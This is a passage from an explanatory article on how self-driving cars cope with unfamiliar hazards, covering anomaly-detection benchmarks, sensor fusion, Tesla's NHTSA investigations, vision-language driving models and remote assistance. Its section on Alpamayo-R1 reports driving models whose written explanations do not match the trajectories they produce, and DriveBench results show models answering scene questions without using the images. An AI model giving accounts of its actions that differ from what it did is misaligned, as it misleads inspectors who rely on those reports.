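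But no method performs well on every test. PixOOD has the best average precision on Lost and Found, yet on the Anomaly track it flags more than half of all normal pixels at 95% recall. LARAD has the best average precision on the Anomaly track, but its FPR95 on Lost and Found is no better than plain softmax's. (The Fishyscapes figures come from two papers that may have used different images, so small differences are not meaningful.) Mu and colleagues explain that a method that relies on the layout of a scene is less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. A ladder at 110 metres is one such obstacle. OoDDINO does well on small obstacles, but Mu and colleagues consider it too slow for a car because it passes its results to additional large models.

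These scores also overstate how well the methods detect objects, because they count pixels. Suppose the test images contain an overturned trailer of 100,000 pixels and a ladder of 1,000. Software can flag the whole trailer, miss the whole ladder and still have a recall of 99%. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) also reports a score that counts objects. On the Obstacle track, Mask2Anomaly, a method from 2023, gets 69.8% on that score, while Mu and colleagues give its pixel-based average precision as 93.3%.

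Some researchers now add a model trained on images and text together. Adding one raised average precision on Lost and Found from 46.0% to 69.5% in the same 2026 paper. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reached 75.0% without retraining the segmentation network.

Nearly all these tests take place in clear weather, so Schmidt and colleagues added simulated fog to Lost and Found and tested two networks that had never trained on unusual objects. Prior2Former's FPR95 hardly changed, rising from 16.8% without fog to 17.6% in the thickest fog. U3HS's FPR95 rose from 26.1% without fog to 45.4% in the thinnest fog.

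This result doesn't fit well with their finding on Cityscapes that thin fog was hard to detect but did little harm, which suggests that a car needs to notice only harmful fog. On Lost and Found, their fog detector could barely detect the thin fog that nearly doubled the false positives of U3HS, and the detector's own false-positive rate was 92.3%. Whether undetected fog is harmless therefore depends on the network, and a developer has to check this for each one.

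### What no algorithm can learn

Could a good enough algorithm learn to recognise anything unfamiliar? Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that in general it can't. They imagine an algorithm A that trains on n examples of known things. It then faces a world D that contains both known and unknown things, and R_D measures its average error there. The task is learnable for a given set of worlds if, in every one of them,

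E[R_D(A(S_n))] − inf R_D(h) ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows.

S_n is the training sample, and inf R_D(h) is the lowest error that any model of the chosen type could achieve. With enough data, the algorithm must get arbitrarily close to that error, whatever the unknown things turn out to be. Fang and colleagues proved that, except in trivial cases, no algorithm can do this if the set includes every possible world.

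Suppose that in world A, every grey patch with a certain look is asphalt, while in world B, two thirds of the patches with exactly that look are concrete slabs lying on the road. The training examples show only asphalt, so they are the same in both worlds, and the algorithm produces the same model. The best model for A accepts all such patches. In B, accepting them is wrong two thirds of the time, while flagging them is wrong only one third of the time. The same model therefore can't be best in both worlds, and training it on more pictures of asphalt won't change that.

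This proof assumes that some known and unknown things look alike. Fang and colleagues also proved an impossibility result for cases where the two never look alike. It applies when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the type of model has limited capacity, as an ordinary network of fixed size does.

The theorem concerns all possible worlds at once, so a detector can still work well on the roads where a particular car drives. Fang and colleagues also prove that the task is learnable under some restrictions, for example when the number of possible inputs is finite and the type of model is rich enough (though for camera images that number is enormous). Developers can also train on examples of unusual objects, which the theorem assumes they don't have. A second sensor changes the problem too, since a lidar could measure that the slab is higher than the asphalt. But an approval authority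 should be suspicious of any claim that a detector recognises "unknown objects" if the claim doesn't specify which kinds.

### 360 false alarms an hour

Suppose a novelty detector raises a false alarm in 1% of frames and the camera delivers ten frames a second. That is one false alarm every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. If the car meets a real unknown hazard once in a thousand hours, there are 360,000 false alarms for every real one. An alarm then gives the planner almost no information, even if the detector never misses a hazard. To have only one false alarm for every real one, the detector would need a false alarm rate of one in 36 million frames.

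The benchmark scores don't measure how close current methods are to this. An FPR95 of 0.06% still leaves 1,200 false pixels per image, which could form a convincing object in every frame or be harmless specks along the edges of cars.

Tracking over time removes many false alarms. If the car reacts only when an alarm appears in the same place in three consecutive frames, and if errors in different frames are independent, the probability of a false alarm falls from 1% to 0.01³, or one in a million. At 36,000 frames an hour, that is one false alarm about every 28 hours. Waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 seconds, in which the car travels almost 7 metres at 120 km/h, so it would have to start detecting the ladder at about 117 metres instead of 110.

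Requiring an alarm in three consecutive frames also makes the car miss more objects. If the detector finds the ladder in 95% of frames, it finds it in all three of a given set of consecutive frames only 86% of the time. Requiring alarms in any three out of five frames instead raises the probability of detection to 99.9%, but increases false alarms to about one every three hours.

False alarms are also unlikely to be independent from frame to frame, because a tar patch that looks like an object in one frame will probably look like one in the next. If 1% of the false alarms persist in this way, 3.6 an hour remain. Tracking can remove some of these too. As the car moves, a real object grows in the image at a rate that fits its distance, and its top shifts against the road behind it. A tar patch is flat, so it shows no such shift. At long range these changes are tiny, so the tracker may need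 more frames than the car has time to collect.

False alarms can make a vehicle brake needlessly. NHTSA spent four years investigating complaints that Teslas slowed down unexpectedly, in a case covering 695,000 vehicles. It closed the case on 2 July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Pavlitska and colleagues also rate false obstacles as less dangerous than missed ones, partly because a driver may be able to regain control. The difference may be smaller in a driverless taxi, where nobody can do so.

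### Detecting without recognising

A car can do without novelty scores if it can measure that something is in the way. Lidar software can estimate the surface of the road and report every echo from above it, whatever the object is. Resolution limits the distance at which this works for small objects. With the 0.1-degree beam spacing assumed earlier, the beams are 8 centimetres apart at about 45 metres, so within that distance at least one beam has to hit the 8-centimetre rail of the ladder. A car can stop in 45 metres from about 73 km/h, but not from 120 km/h. Radar has a longer range, and newer types also measure height, which helps to tell an object on the road from a bridge above it.

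Two cameras side by side can measure distance as well. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and this difference, the disparity d, gives the distance Z:

Z = f · B / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras. With f = 2,000 pixels and B = 30 centimetres, an object at 110 metres has a disparity of 5.45 pixels. An error of a quarter of a pixel shifts the estimate by about 5 metres. To tell the ladder from road paint, the software has to notice that the top of the rail is 8 centimetres above the asphalt. If the cameras are 1.5 metres above the road, paint that appears at the same height in the image would be 116 metres away and would have a disparity of 5.16 pixels. The whole difference between a ladder and a painted line is 0.3 pixels.

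An occupancy grid combines such measurements over time. The software divides the space around the car into cells and keeps a probability that each cell contains something. An echo from a cell raises the probability, and a laser pulse that passes through it lowers the probability. Engineers usually do the sum with log-odds, L = log[p/(1 − p)], because independent pieces of evidence then simply add up:

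L_new = L_old + log[p_echo / (1 − p_echo)].

Suppose the software starts by giving a cell a 50% chance of being occupied, and each echo on its own would raise that to 70%. After three echoes, the odds are (0.7/0.3)³, or 12.7 to 1, and the probability is 93%. The planner can then avoid the cell even if the software can't identify what is in it.

Learned occupancy networks produce a similar grid from camera images. Developers train them on scenes for which lidar or a 3D reconstruction shows which cells are full. The network doesn't need to recognise an object as a ladder to mark its cells as full. It can often fill in the shape of something it has never seen, because it has learned how solid things look in general. But because it learned this from data, it can still mark an object as empty space if the object looks very unlike anything in the training scenes, so novelty remains a problem, though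 a milder one. Small objects can also disappear in the grid. For example, a ladder lying flat takes up only a fifth of the height of a 40-centimetre cell.

Avoiding every occupied cell doesn't work for all hazards. Still water reflects laser pulses away from the car, or returns echoes that seem to come from below the road. Even a car that recognises water can't measure how deep it is. The links of a chain across a driveway may be only a few centimetres thick, so most beams pass above or below it. A plastic bag fills several cells and gives good echoes, so the car will brake hard for it unnecessarily on a motorway. The car can't tell the bag from a rock by geometry alone. It needs to recognise the object, or at least notice that it moves in the wind.

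Chains and floods have both led to recalls of driverless taxis. Tesla promises better detection of debris and chains, and better avoidance of deep standing water, in version 15 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance software. The release notes from November 2026, which Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reprints, also give Tesla's own figure of "25x better handling of safety critical cases".

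### Two sensors with one weakness

Many developers combine cameras, lidar and radar in the hope that one will notice what another misses. Suppose each of two channels misses one hazard in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same hazard with a probability of

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000.

Suppose that 1% of the misses have a cause that affects both channels. These shared misses alone have a probability of 0.01 × 1/10,000, or one in a million. The pair then misses objects a hundred times as often as in the first calculation, and reducing either channel's independent misses would make almost no difference.

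A single cause can impair several sensors or networks at once. Heavy spray from a lorry weakens both camera images and lidar echoes. Mud can cover two sensors behind the same panel, and a calibration error misaligns the data that the software tries to combine. If annotators left planks unmarked in both the images and the lidar data, the camera and lidar networks both learned to ignore planks. An object's low height makes it hard for every sensor to detect.

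It's much harder to measure how often this happens. If one channel misses one hazard in 10,000, a test team needs a million encounters with hazards to see 100 misses, and if the other channel shares 1% of them, the team should expect to find only one shared miss. The team may meet unusual objects only a few dozen times, so it can only guess the shared fraction for them. A safety argument that multiplies two small probabilities therefore depends mostly on this fraction, which nobody has measured.

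The developer also has to decide what the car does when the channels disagree. If the car reacts when either channel raises an alarm, it misses few hazards but gets roughly 720 false alarms an hour at the rates assumed earlier. If it reacts only when both agree, independent false alarms fall to 3.6 an hour, but it misses about two hazards in 10,000, compared with one for a single channel. Adding a sensor gives the developer better options, but they still have to trade false alarms against misses.

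### Tesla's cameras in fog and glare

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. Elon Musk, its chief executive, gave two reasons in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He said the cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than information. He also said that "humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets", so cameras and artificial networks should be able to do the same.

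The first reason is serious because radar produces false reflections, and software that has to reconcile a clear image with a doubtful echo may brake for nothing. A single type of sensor is also cheaper, and competitors such as Waymo use more expensive equipment, according to TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe*. Radar or lidar would not necessarily have detected the ladder at 110 metres.

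The comparison with human eyes is weaker. It shows at most that cameras could be enough for a system that understands the road as a human does, and people also crash in fog and low sun. Jalopnik asks why a car shouldn't use sensors that perceive more than people can, and argues that poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. This is largely true of radar but less true of lidar, because fog and dust scatter laser light too. The redundancy calculation does favour the critics, because glare from a low sun can affect all the forward-facing cameras, so a car's eight cameras can't be counted as independent channels in those conditions.

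A camera-only car therefore depends heavily on detecting when its cameras have stopped working well. Tesla's software for this, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, has much the same task as Schmidt and colleagues' fog detector. NHTSA began investigating the software in October 2024 and upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before impact.

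NHTSA reviewed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. There may be other crashes, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling kept it from identifying all those that occurred while the system was on.

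These findings give real examples of camera performance deteriorating in common driving conditions without the software detecting it in time. They don't prove that radar would have prevented the crashes. FSD only assists a driver, so the case is as much about late warnings as about missed objects.

The investigation now covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Jalopnik. On 2 July 2026, the day it closed the case about unexpected braking, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The request asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also asks for test results on "direct photon counting", a method that Tesla says eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Finally, it asks which poor-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, but Tesla can list only those it has already discovered.

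NHTSA also wants everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The title has attracted attention, but the contents are not public. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* cautions that the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case, so it does not show that Tesla regretted removing radar. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. NHTSA has not announced a recall, although an engineering analysis is often the last step before one.

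## Can models with general knowledge interpret unusual scenes?

Lidar can detect a ball in a residential street, but it can't predict that a child may follow. Some developers try to supply this knowledge with a vision-language model, which learns from images and text and can describe a scene in words. An encoder turns the camera image into tokens, lists of numbers that each represent a small part of the picture. A language model processes these tokens with a written question and outputs an answer one word or part of a word at a time, so long answers take longer. Because much of the training text comes from the internet, the model may have learned facts about balls, parades and ladders that no driving dataset contains.

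Developers can run such a model alongside the ordinary driving software as a monitor, prepare training data with it in a data centre, or use it to drive the vehicle.

### A slow monitor

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, describe a monitor from Stanford and NVIDIA called AESOP. An object detector first turns the camera image into a short written description. A small language model converts the description into a vector e, and descriptions with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software compares the vector with stored vectors e₁, e₂, … from uneventful trips:

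s = −max_i [ (e_i · e) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e‖) ].

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If the most similar stored scene has a cosine of 0.95, the score is −0.95. If the highest cosine is only 0.6, the score is −0.6, which is more suspicious. Sinha and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of the ordinary scenes score below it.

When a scene exceeds the threshold, a larger language model receives the description and a list of possible responses. It outputs either "continue" or one of the fallback manoeuvres.

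The detector and the small model together take about 0.05 seconds on a computer built for robots. The larger model is much slower. GPT-3.5 Turbo, queried over a network and asked to reason step by step, took 3.1 seconds on average, and GPT-4 took 18.9. At 120 km/h a car covers 103 metres in 3.1 seconds, so it would have almost reached the ladder 110 metres ahead by the time GPT-3.5 Turbo answered.

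AESOP's planner therefore keeps several escape trajectories ready, all identical for the first K time steps, where K is the longest time the large model may need to answer. After an alarm, the vehicle follows the shared part, which usually means slowing down, so every escape is still possible when the answer arrives. Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle then reaches whichever safe region the model chose, if the answer comes in time and the vehicle moves as the planner's equations predict. The drone reached the chosen region in all 500 simulated flights. With a planner that ignored the delay, it did so in 23% of flights.

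The proof doesn't cover whether the model chose correctly. In written scenes involving an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and in 10% of the harmless ones.

For cars, Sinha and colleagues used a simulator to recreate documented failures, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard and a lorry carrying switched-off traffic lights. The fast stage, using the language model Mistral, flagged 95% of the anomalous observations and 5% of the normal ones. GPT-4, asked directly for a verdict, flagged 74% of the anomalous observations and 19% of the normal ones. Two conventional novelty detectors caught only 40% of the anomalies.

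The 95% figure overstates how well the method would work with a real detector, because the simulator gave Mistral the correct list of objects. Another version compared the images directly instead of using a written description, and caught 86% of anomalies with 5% false alarms. But when the stored images came only from routes that never passed an anomaly, false alarms rose to 57%, because the software flagged streets merely because they looked different from the stored images.

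Mistral takes about a third of a second per scene, so it can check roughly 10,800 scenes an hour, and even a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 540 false alarms. If the large model dismissed nine out of ten, as GPT-4 did in the air-taxi scenes, 54 needless interventions an hour would remain. The two stages together would catch 0.95 × 0.89, or 85%, of dangerous anomalies. These rates come from different tests, so the result is only a rough guide. When the monitor misses something, the car is no worse off than without a monitor, and most false alarms only cause delays.

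### A teacher in the data centre

The chipmaker NVIDIA released the Alpamayo 2 Super model in August 2026. It has 34 billion parameters and needs about 70 gigabytes of memory, so it is far too large for an ordinary car computer. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* describes the Alpamayo models as "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes". Developers use the large model's outputs to train a smaller student model that runs in the car.

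Alpamayo 2 Super can also label recordings. It takes video from up to seven cameras, the car's earlier motion and, by default, the path the car took afterwards. For each selected moment, it records the objects that mattered, draws boxes around them, and writes a short text connecting them to the driving decision, which NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation. Because the model is working on recordings, its processing time doesn't delay the car. NVIDIA expects it to shorten labelling from months to days.

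A wrong label goes into the training data, where the student model may learn the mistake and repeat it in every car that runs it, much as detectors learn to ignore planks that annotators left unmarked. NVIDIA compared the labels with those of experts on 8,000 internal clips and reports a similarity of 0.652, against 0.450 for a general model, Qwen3-VL 32B. Another NVIDIA model judged the similarity, and the score is not the share of correct labels. NVIDIA also reports the same two scores for a test of question answering, so one pair may be a copying error.

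Knowing the car's later path makes labelling easier, but it also makes it easier to give a plausible but wrong reason for what the car did. Suppose a driver slowed down for a ball, but the label gives a traffic light further on as the reason. The label fits the car's motion, but a model trained on it doesn't learn to slow down for the ball. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first model in the series, notes that automatic labels may contain faulty causes and that a model can overfit to them.

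### The model as driver

The most direct approach is Waymo's *EMMA* (2024), a version of Google's Gemini that takes raw camera images and outputs trajectories, objects and road layout as plain text. This lets a single model do several driving tasks, depending on the prompt, and write out its reasoning before it answers.

But writing a trajectory as tokens is slow. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that 127 trajectory tokens took 222 milliseconds, while a separate decoder produced a trajectory in under 9. NVIDIA's model therefore uses language only for the reasoning. In most of the experiments it received images from two front cameras and the car's recent motion. It outputs a short explanation and then an acceleration and a curvature for each of 64 steps of a tenth of a second. The decoder starts with random values u and corrects them in a few small steps:

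u_new = u_old + δ · v(u_old, o, r).

Here o stands for the images and past motion, r for the written reasoning and δ for the step size, for example 0.2 when there are five steps. The network v has learned from recorded driving which direction leads from random values towards a realistic manoeuvre. Accelerations and curvatures describe a path that a car can follow, whereas freely chosen positions might not.

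The whole computation takes 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 3.3 metres. Generating about 40 tokens of reasoning takes 70 of those milliseconds. The 2024 monitor's delays of several seconds are therefore no longer a reason to rule out short explanations, although NVIDIA measured the 99 milliseconds on a powerful workstation card. If the output is wrong, the car follows a wrong trajectory unless other software intervenes.

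NVIDIA tested whether the reasoning improves the driving by comparing the model with one that outputs only trajectories. Both drove through 75 difficult simulated scenes of 20 seconds each. The share of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%, and close encounters fell from 4% to 3%. The paper's abstract presents the second result as a 25% reduction, but it amounts to about one scene, and the margins of error are plus or minus 3 and 2 percentage points. The average distance between events for which the car was at fault hardly changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres. Other road users repeated their recorded movements, so they couldn't react to the car. (NVIDIA's later summary claims a 35% reduction in close encounters, but in the paper that figure belongs to leaving the road.)

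Alpamayo 2 Super scored 1.50 in a larger simulation of 913 scenes, compared with 1.37 for its predecessor, Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. The score is roughly the number of kilometres between events in which the car leaves the road or comes too close to somebody. There was almost no gain on recorded scenes, where the closest of six predicted trajectories was on average 0.911 metres from the recorded one, against 0.916 for the predecessor, which has less than a third as many parameters. This measure is generous because the car can drive only one of the six trajectories, which may not be the closest.

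GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.502 on NVIDIA's test of reasoning about unfamiliar driving scenes, compared with 0.433 for Alpamayo 2 Super. This is decent evidence that broad knowledge helps with interpreting unusual scenes, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 could steer a car through them.

### How Waymo scores a response to a rare scene

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a Waymo dataset of 4,021 clips chosen because they are unusual. Software searched Waymo's driving logs for 11 categories, including roadworks, debris, cyclists and special vehicles. The search applied rules to the logs' automatic labels and used Gemini to find particular rare objects. From one sample of 6,391,012 miles, it selected 6,888 miles. People then checked these and kept about 30%, or 0.03% of the original sample.

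That is about one mile in 3,100. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would cover about three such miles, so these scenes are far more common than the surprises in Koopman's calculations, which occur once per million miles or less often. The method also favours events that somebody thought to search for. An object that Waymo's perception missed and nobody described to Gemini could easily remain in the discarded 99.97%.

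There may be several good ways to avoid a fallen scooter, so comparing a model's trajectory with what the car did would be unfair. Xu and colleagues therefore asked trained raters to find the moment when the critical event becomes visible and to choose three different trajectories for the next five seconds, at least one of which had to be good. Each trajectory starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a violation of safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can take off more when several violations coincide.

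A model's trajectory then earns points for being close to one of the three:

score = R × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0).

R is the rating of the human-chosen trajectory. To get m, the software divides the distance from that trajectory by the permitted distance, once along the road and once across it, and uses the larger result. For a car that starts at 40 km/h or more, the permitted distances are 4 metres along the road and 1 metre across it after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five seconds. The software takes the best of the three scores at each time, averages the two, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

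Suppose that after three seconds a model's trajectory is 1.5 metres to the side of one rated 10, and after five seconds it is within the limit. The score at three seconds is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2, the score at five seconds is 10, and the average is 6.6.

The tolerance along the road is a weakness. If the best trajectory brakes from 50 km/h and stops 2 metres before a child, a trajectory that stops 3 metres further on would hit the child, but it is within both limits and also earns 10. A single safety violation also has little effect, since a rated trajectory with one still has 8 points. The score measures whether a model chooses roughly the right manoeuvre, which is useful for research but far from proof that the car would avoid a collision.

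Among the submissions that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, a vision-language model called Poutine scored highest, at 7.986. Its developers used the score itself as the reward in training, which probably helped. Two other vision-language models scored 7.736 and 7.556. UniPlan, which generates trajectories without language, scored higher than both at 7.779, and a lightweight network with no language model scored 7.543. Poutine's lead is encouraging, but written reasoning did not consistently produce better responses to rare scenes.

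### Answers to black images

A model can also give a good answer without using the camera. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 vision-language models on DriveBench, a benchmark of 20,498 questions and answers about street scenes. They degraded the images in 15 ways, such as fog, water on the lens and lost frames, and finally replaced them with plain black ones.

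The table lists some of the models and the percentage of multiple-choice questions each answered correctly. Perception questions were about how another road user was moving, and behaviour questions were about what the car itself would do next.

| Model | Perception, clean images | Perception, black images | Behaviour, clean images | Behaviour, black images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
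| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |
| Random guessing | 33 | 33 | 25 | 25 |

GPT-4o answered perception questions as well without a picture as with one. The questions named the camera and the object's position in the image, which gave the models clues, because a car in the middle of the front camera's view is usually going straight. Xie and colleagues took their questions from a dataset in which "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own movement. They rebalanced the answers, but evidently some patterns remained.

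People answered 93.3% of the perception questions correctly with clean images, and their accuracy dropped considerably when the images were degraded. Most models' scores barely changed. A developer might easily have mistaken this for robustness if the test had not also included black images.

The result proves that a respectable score on such questions is no evidence that a model used the camera images. GPT-4o may still use the pictures, since it could have answered different questions correctly with and without them. The large Qwen model and LLaVA-NeXT clearly did worse without pictures.

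The models could often identify the damage when asked. Qwen2-VL 7B named the weather problem correctly in 76.7% of cases. When the question itself mentioned the damage, several models began to answer that they could not judge from the image, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 percentage points for a crashed camera. This drop is a good sign, since refusing is the right answer to an unreadable image, but a car can't rely on being told about the damage first.

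These models date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones are better at connecting words with objects. Alpamayo 2 Super draws a box around each object it mentions, so a box around empty road would reveal an invented object. NVIDIA reports an overlap with the correct box of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.17 for Qwen3-VL 32B. This is real progress on the weakness that DriveBench exposed. Alpamayo 2 Super also scores 79.2 on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, compared with 56.0 for GPT-4o. The LingoQA result isn't conclusive, because DriveBench showed that a model can earn points without using the image. NVIDIA's published benchmark table has no scores for blank or damaged images. The problem is smaller than it was, but nobody should treat it as solved until developers repeat the black-image test on the new models, which an approval authority could easily require.

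### Explanations that don't match the driving

A written reason for each manoeuvre would let an inspector check whether the car slowed down because of the ball or by luck, but only if the text describes what actually determined the trajectory.

*Alpamayo-R1* measures part of this. Software translates the model's trajectory into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and checks whether its explanation describes the same actions. After ordinary training, the two matched in 62% of cases. NVIDIA then rewarded the model for better reasoning, as graded by another large model. The grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the explanation now matched the driving in only 53% of cases. Adding a reward for consistency raised this to 85%, and adding another for safety left it at 83%. The software counts explanations it can't interpret as mismatches, so these may make up some of the remaining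 17%.

Even a perfect match between the text and the manoeuvre would not prove that the text caused it. The decoder receives both the written reasoning and the processed images, so it could brake because of a feature in the image that is missing from the text.

The text and the driving can also match when both are wrong. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a car approached roadworks with barriers, but the model's text before the extra training described smooth traffic and no obstacles that required a reaction. Driving straight ahead would have matched that description.

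### What this does to certification

General knowledge may cover situations that nobody listed, which a fixed list of classes can't do, but it has no defined limits. Schmidt and colleagues' definition of a corner case depends on knowing what the training data contain. For a vision-language model, those data include internet text and pictures that the car's developer may never have examined, and NVIDIA keeps private the roughly 115,000 hours of driving video used to train Alpamayo 2 Super. Because no one can list what the model knows, an authority can't restrict its use to familiar situations in the way it can restrict a car to dry motorways. A correct answer about one unusual object, such as a ladder, also gives limited assurance about another, such as a mattress.

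The training data may even contain the test scenes. Suppose an authority uses 100 rare scenes, of which 30 were in the training data. A model that gets all 30 right and half of the other 70 scores 65%, although it gets only 50% of new scenes right. The billboard and the lorry with traffic lights in Sinha and colleagues' simulation came from failures that people had already reported online, so GPT-4 may have learned from those reports. As precautions, Waymo withholds the last eight seconds of its test clips, and NVIDIA tests its models in areas left out of the driving data. These measures protect against copying from the driving recordings, but they can't show what the underlying language model learned from the internet. An authority would need new, secret scenes for each major version of a model.

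Developers reply that other software can check the model's output. *Alpamayo-R1* suggests using the written reasoning for safety checks while the car drives, and NVIDIA proposes comparing the trajectory with the stated intention. Both checks compare one output of the model with another, so they would pass the car that overlooked the barriers. A separate lidar check that blocks any path through a solid object would be much more likely to catch that error, and engineers could verify the check without knowing anything about the language model.

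Such a check works for barriers but not for a police officer's gesture or the meaning of a ball, where general knowledge is most useful. One compromise is to let the language model slow the car down but never overrule a red light or an obstacle warning. Its mistakes would then mostly cause delays, though stopping can be dangerous too. AESOP doesn't fully follow this rule, because the large model's "continue" cancels the caution the alarm produced. A car that did follow it could slow down for the ball but would still wait at the red light when the officer waved it through.

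## What does the vehicle do when it does not understand?

A car that waits at a red light while a police officer waves it through is safe for the moment but stuck. Developers prepare for such situations with a series of fallbacks. The car drives more cautiously, requests advice from a person, looks for another route or leaves the conditions it was designed for. If nothing else works, it stops.

### From slowing down to stopping

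Suppose a car is driving through a city at 50 km/h when its lidar detects something low across the lane, 60 metres ahead. It is a fire hose, and the classifier has no label for hoses. The simplest response is to slow down and leave more room. Software can do this when a novelty score is high, when two sensors disagree or when it can't predict what other road users will do. A lower speed shortens the stopping distance and gives the sensors time for more measurements.

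If the planner still finds no acceptable path, the car stops before the hose and requests remote assistance. A staff member recognises the hose and marks the street as closed, and the car plans a new route. The car can also reroute without help if the road is clearly blocked. But the software has to determine how far the problem extends, or the car may turn into the next street and encounter the same fire engines.

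Thick fog or heavy rain can take a car outside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in, so the software compares visibility, weather and position with stated limits. Ideally, the car gets off the affected road while it can still drive well, for example by taking the next motorway exit. Developers can tighten the limits later, as one developer did for bad weather after a recall over flooded roads.

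The last step is the minimal risk condition, in which the car is stationary and stable, preferably off the road but in its lane if necessary. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk need not be minimal. SAE's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

The robotaxi company Cruise defined five "degraded states" for its cars, in order of severity. The engineering firm Exponent describes them in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. In the mildest state the car finished its shift, and in the second it completed the trip under stricter limits. In the third it pulled over. In the fourth it slowed gradually to a stop away from junctions, and in the fifth it stopped quickly in its lane. Each state was triggered by a detected malfunction, so a wrong description of the scene would not trigger any of them if the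 car's equipment was working.

Every step in the chain depends on the car noticing that something is wrong. A car doesn't slow down for a hose that its software has confidently labelled as road paint, and it can't avoid flood water that its sensors report as asphalt. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 scenes that it would handle dangerously without a fallback. The cars notice the problem in 900 of them, and the fallback fails in 1% of those. That makes 9 failures in the scenes where they noticed the problem and 100 in the scenes where they didn't. A perfect fallback would cut the total from 109 to 100, while noticing the problem in 990 scenes, with the same fallback, would cut it to about 20.

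### What remote staff may answer

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work, and all seven replied, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, compares its staff to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. Motional's vehicles stop and send a description of the situation with a proposed plan. A staff member approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. Waymo's staff answer requests from the whole fleet rather than watching particular cars. The requests range from whether the cabin is clean to how to pass an obstacle.

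The ADS keeps driving throughout and can reject the advice. Waymo's letter gives the example of a car that delayed a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was about to enter its path. Tesla also lets its staff, as a last resort, take over a car that is moving at no more than 2 mph (3 km/h) and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

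The companies emphasize the car's ability to reject bad advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". This is plausible when a remote worker suggests a path through a cyclist, because the car can detect the cyclist. It's less plausible when the question is about what a scene means, since the car may have asked because its software couldn't work out the answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. One incident doesn't establish an error rate, but it shows that the software doesn't always catch a wrong answer.

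All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Motional did reveal that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now, which it attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. That may be real progress, but a smaller share doesn't show that total requests have fallen. Waymo says that its requests per mile have fallen and that the software resolves most of them before anyone answers, but it gives no figures for either.

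### How long an answer takes

Markey's office also collected figures for latency, the time a message takes to travel one way between a vehicle and the remote staff. Aurora and Tesla provided none.

| Company | Typical latency (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
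| Motional | 300 to staff, 80 to vehicle | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |

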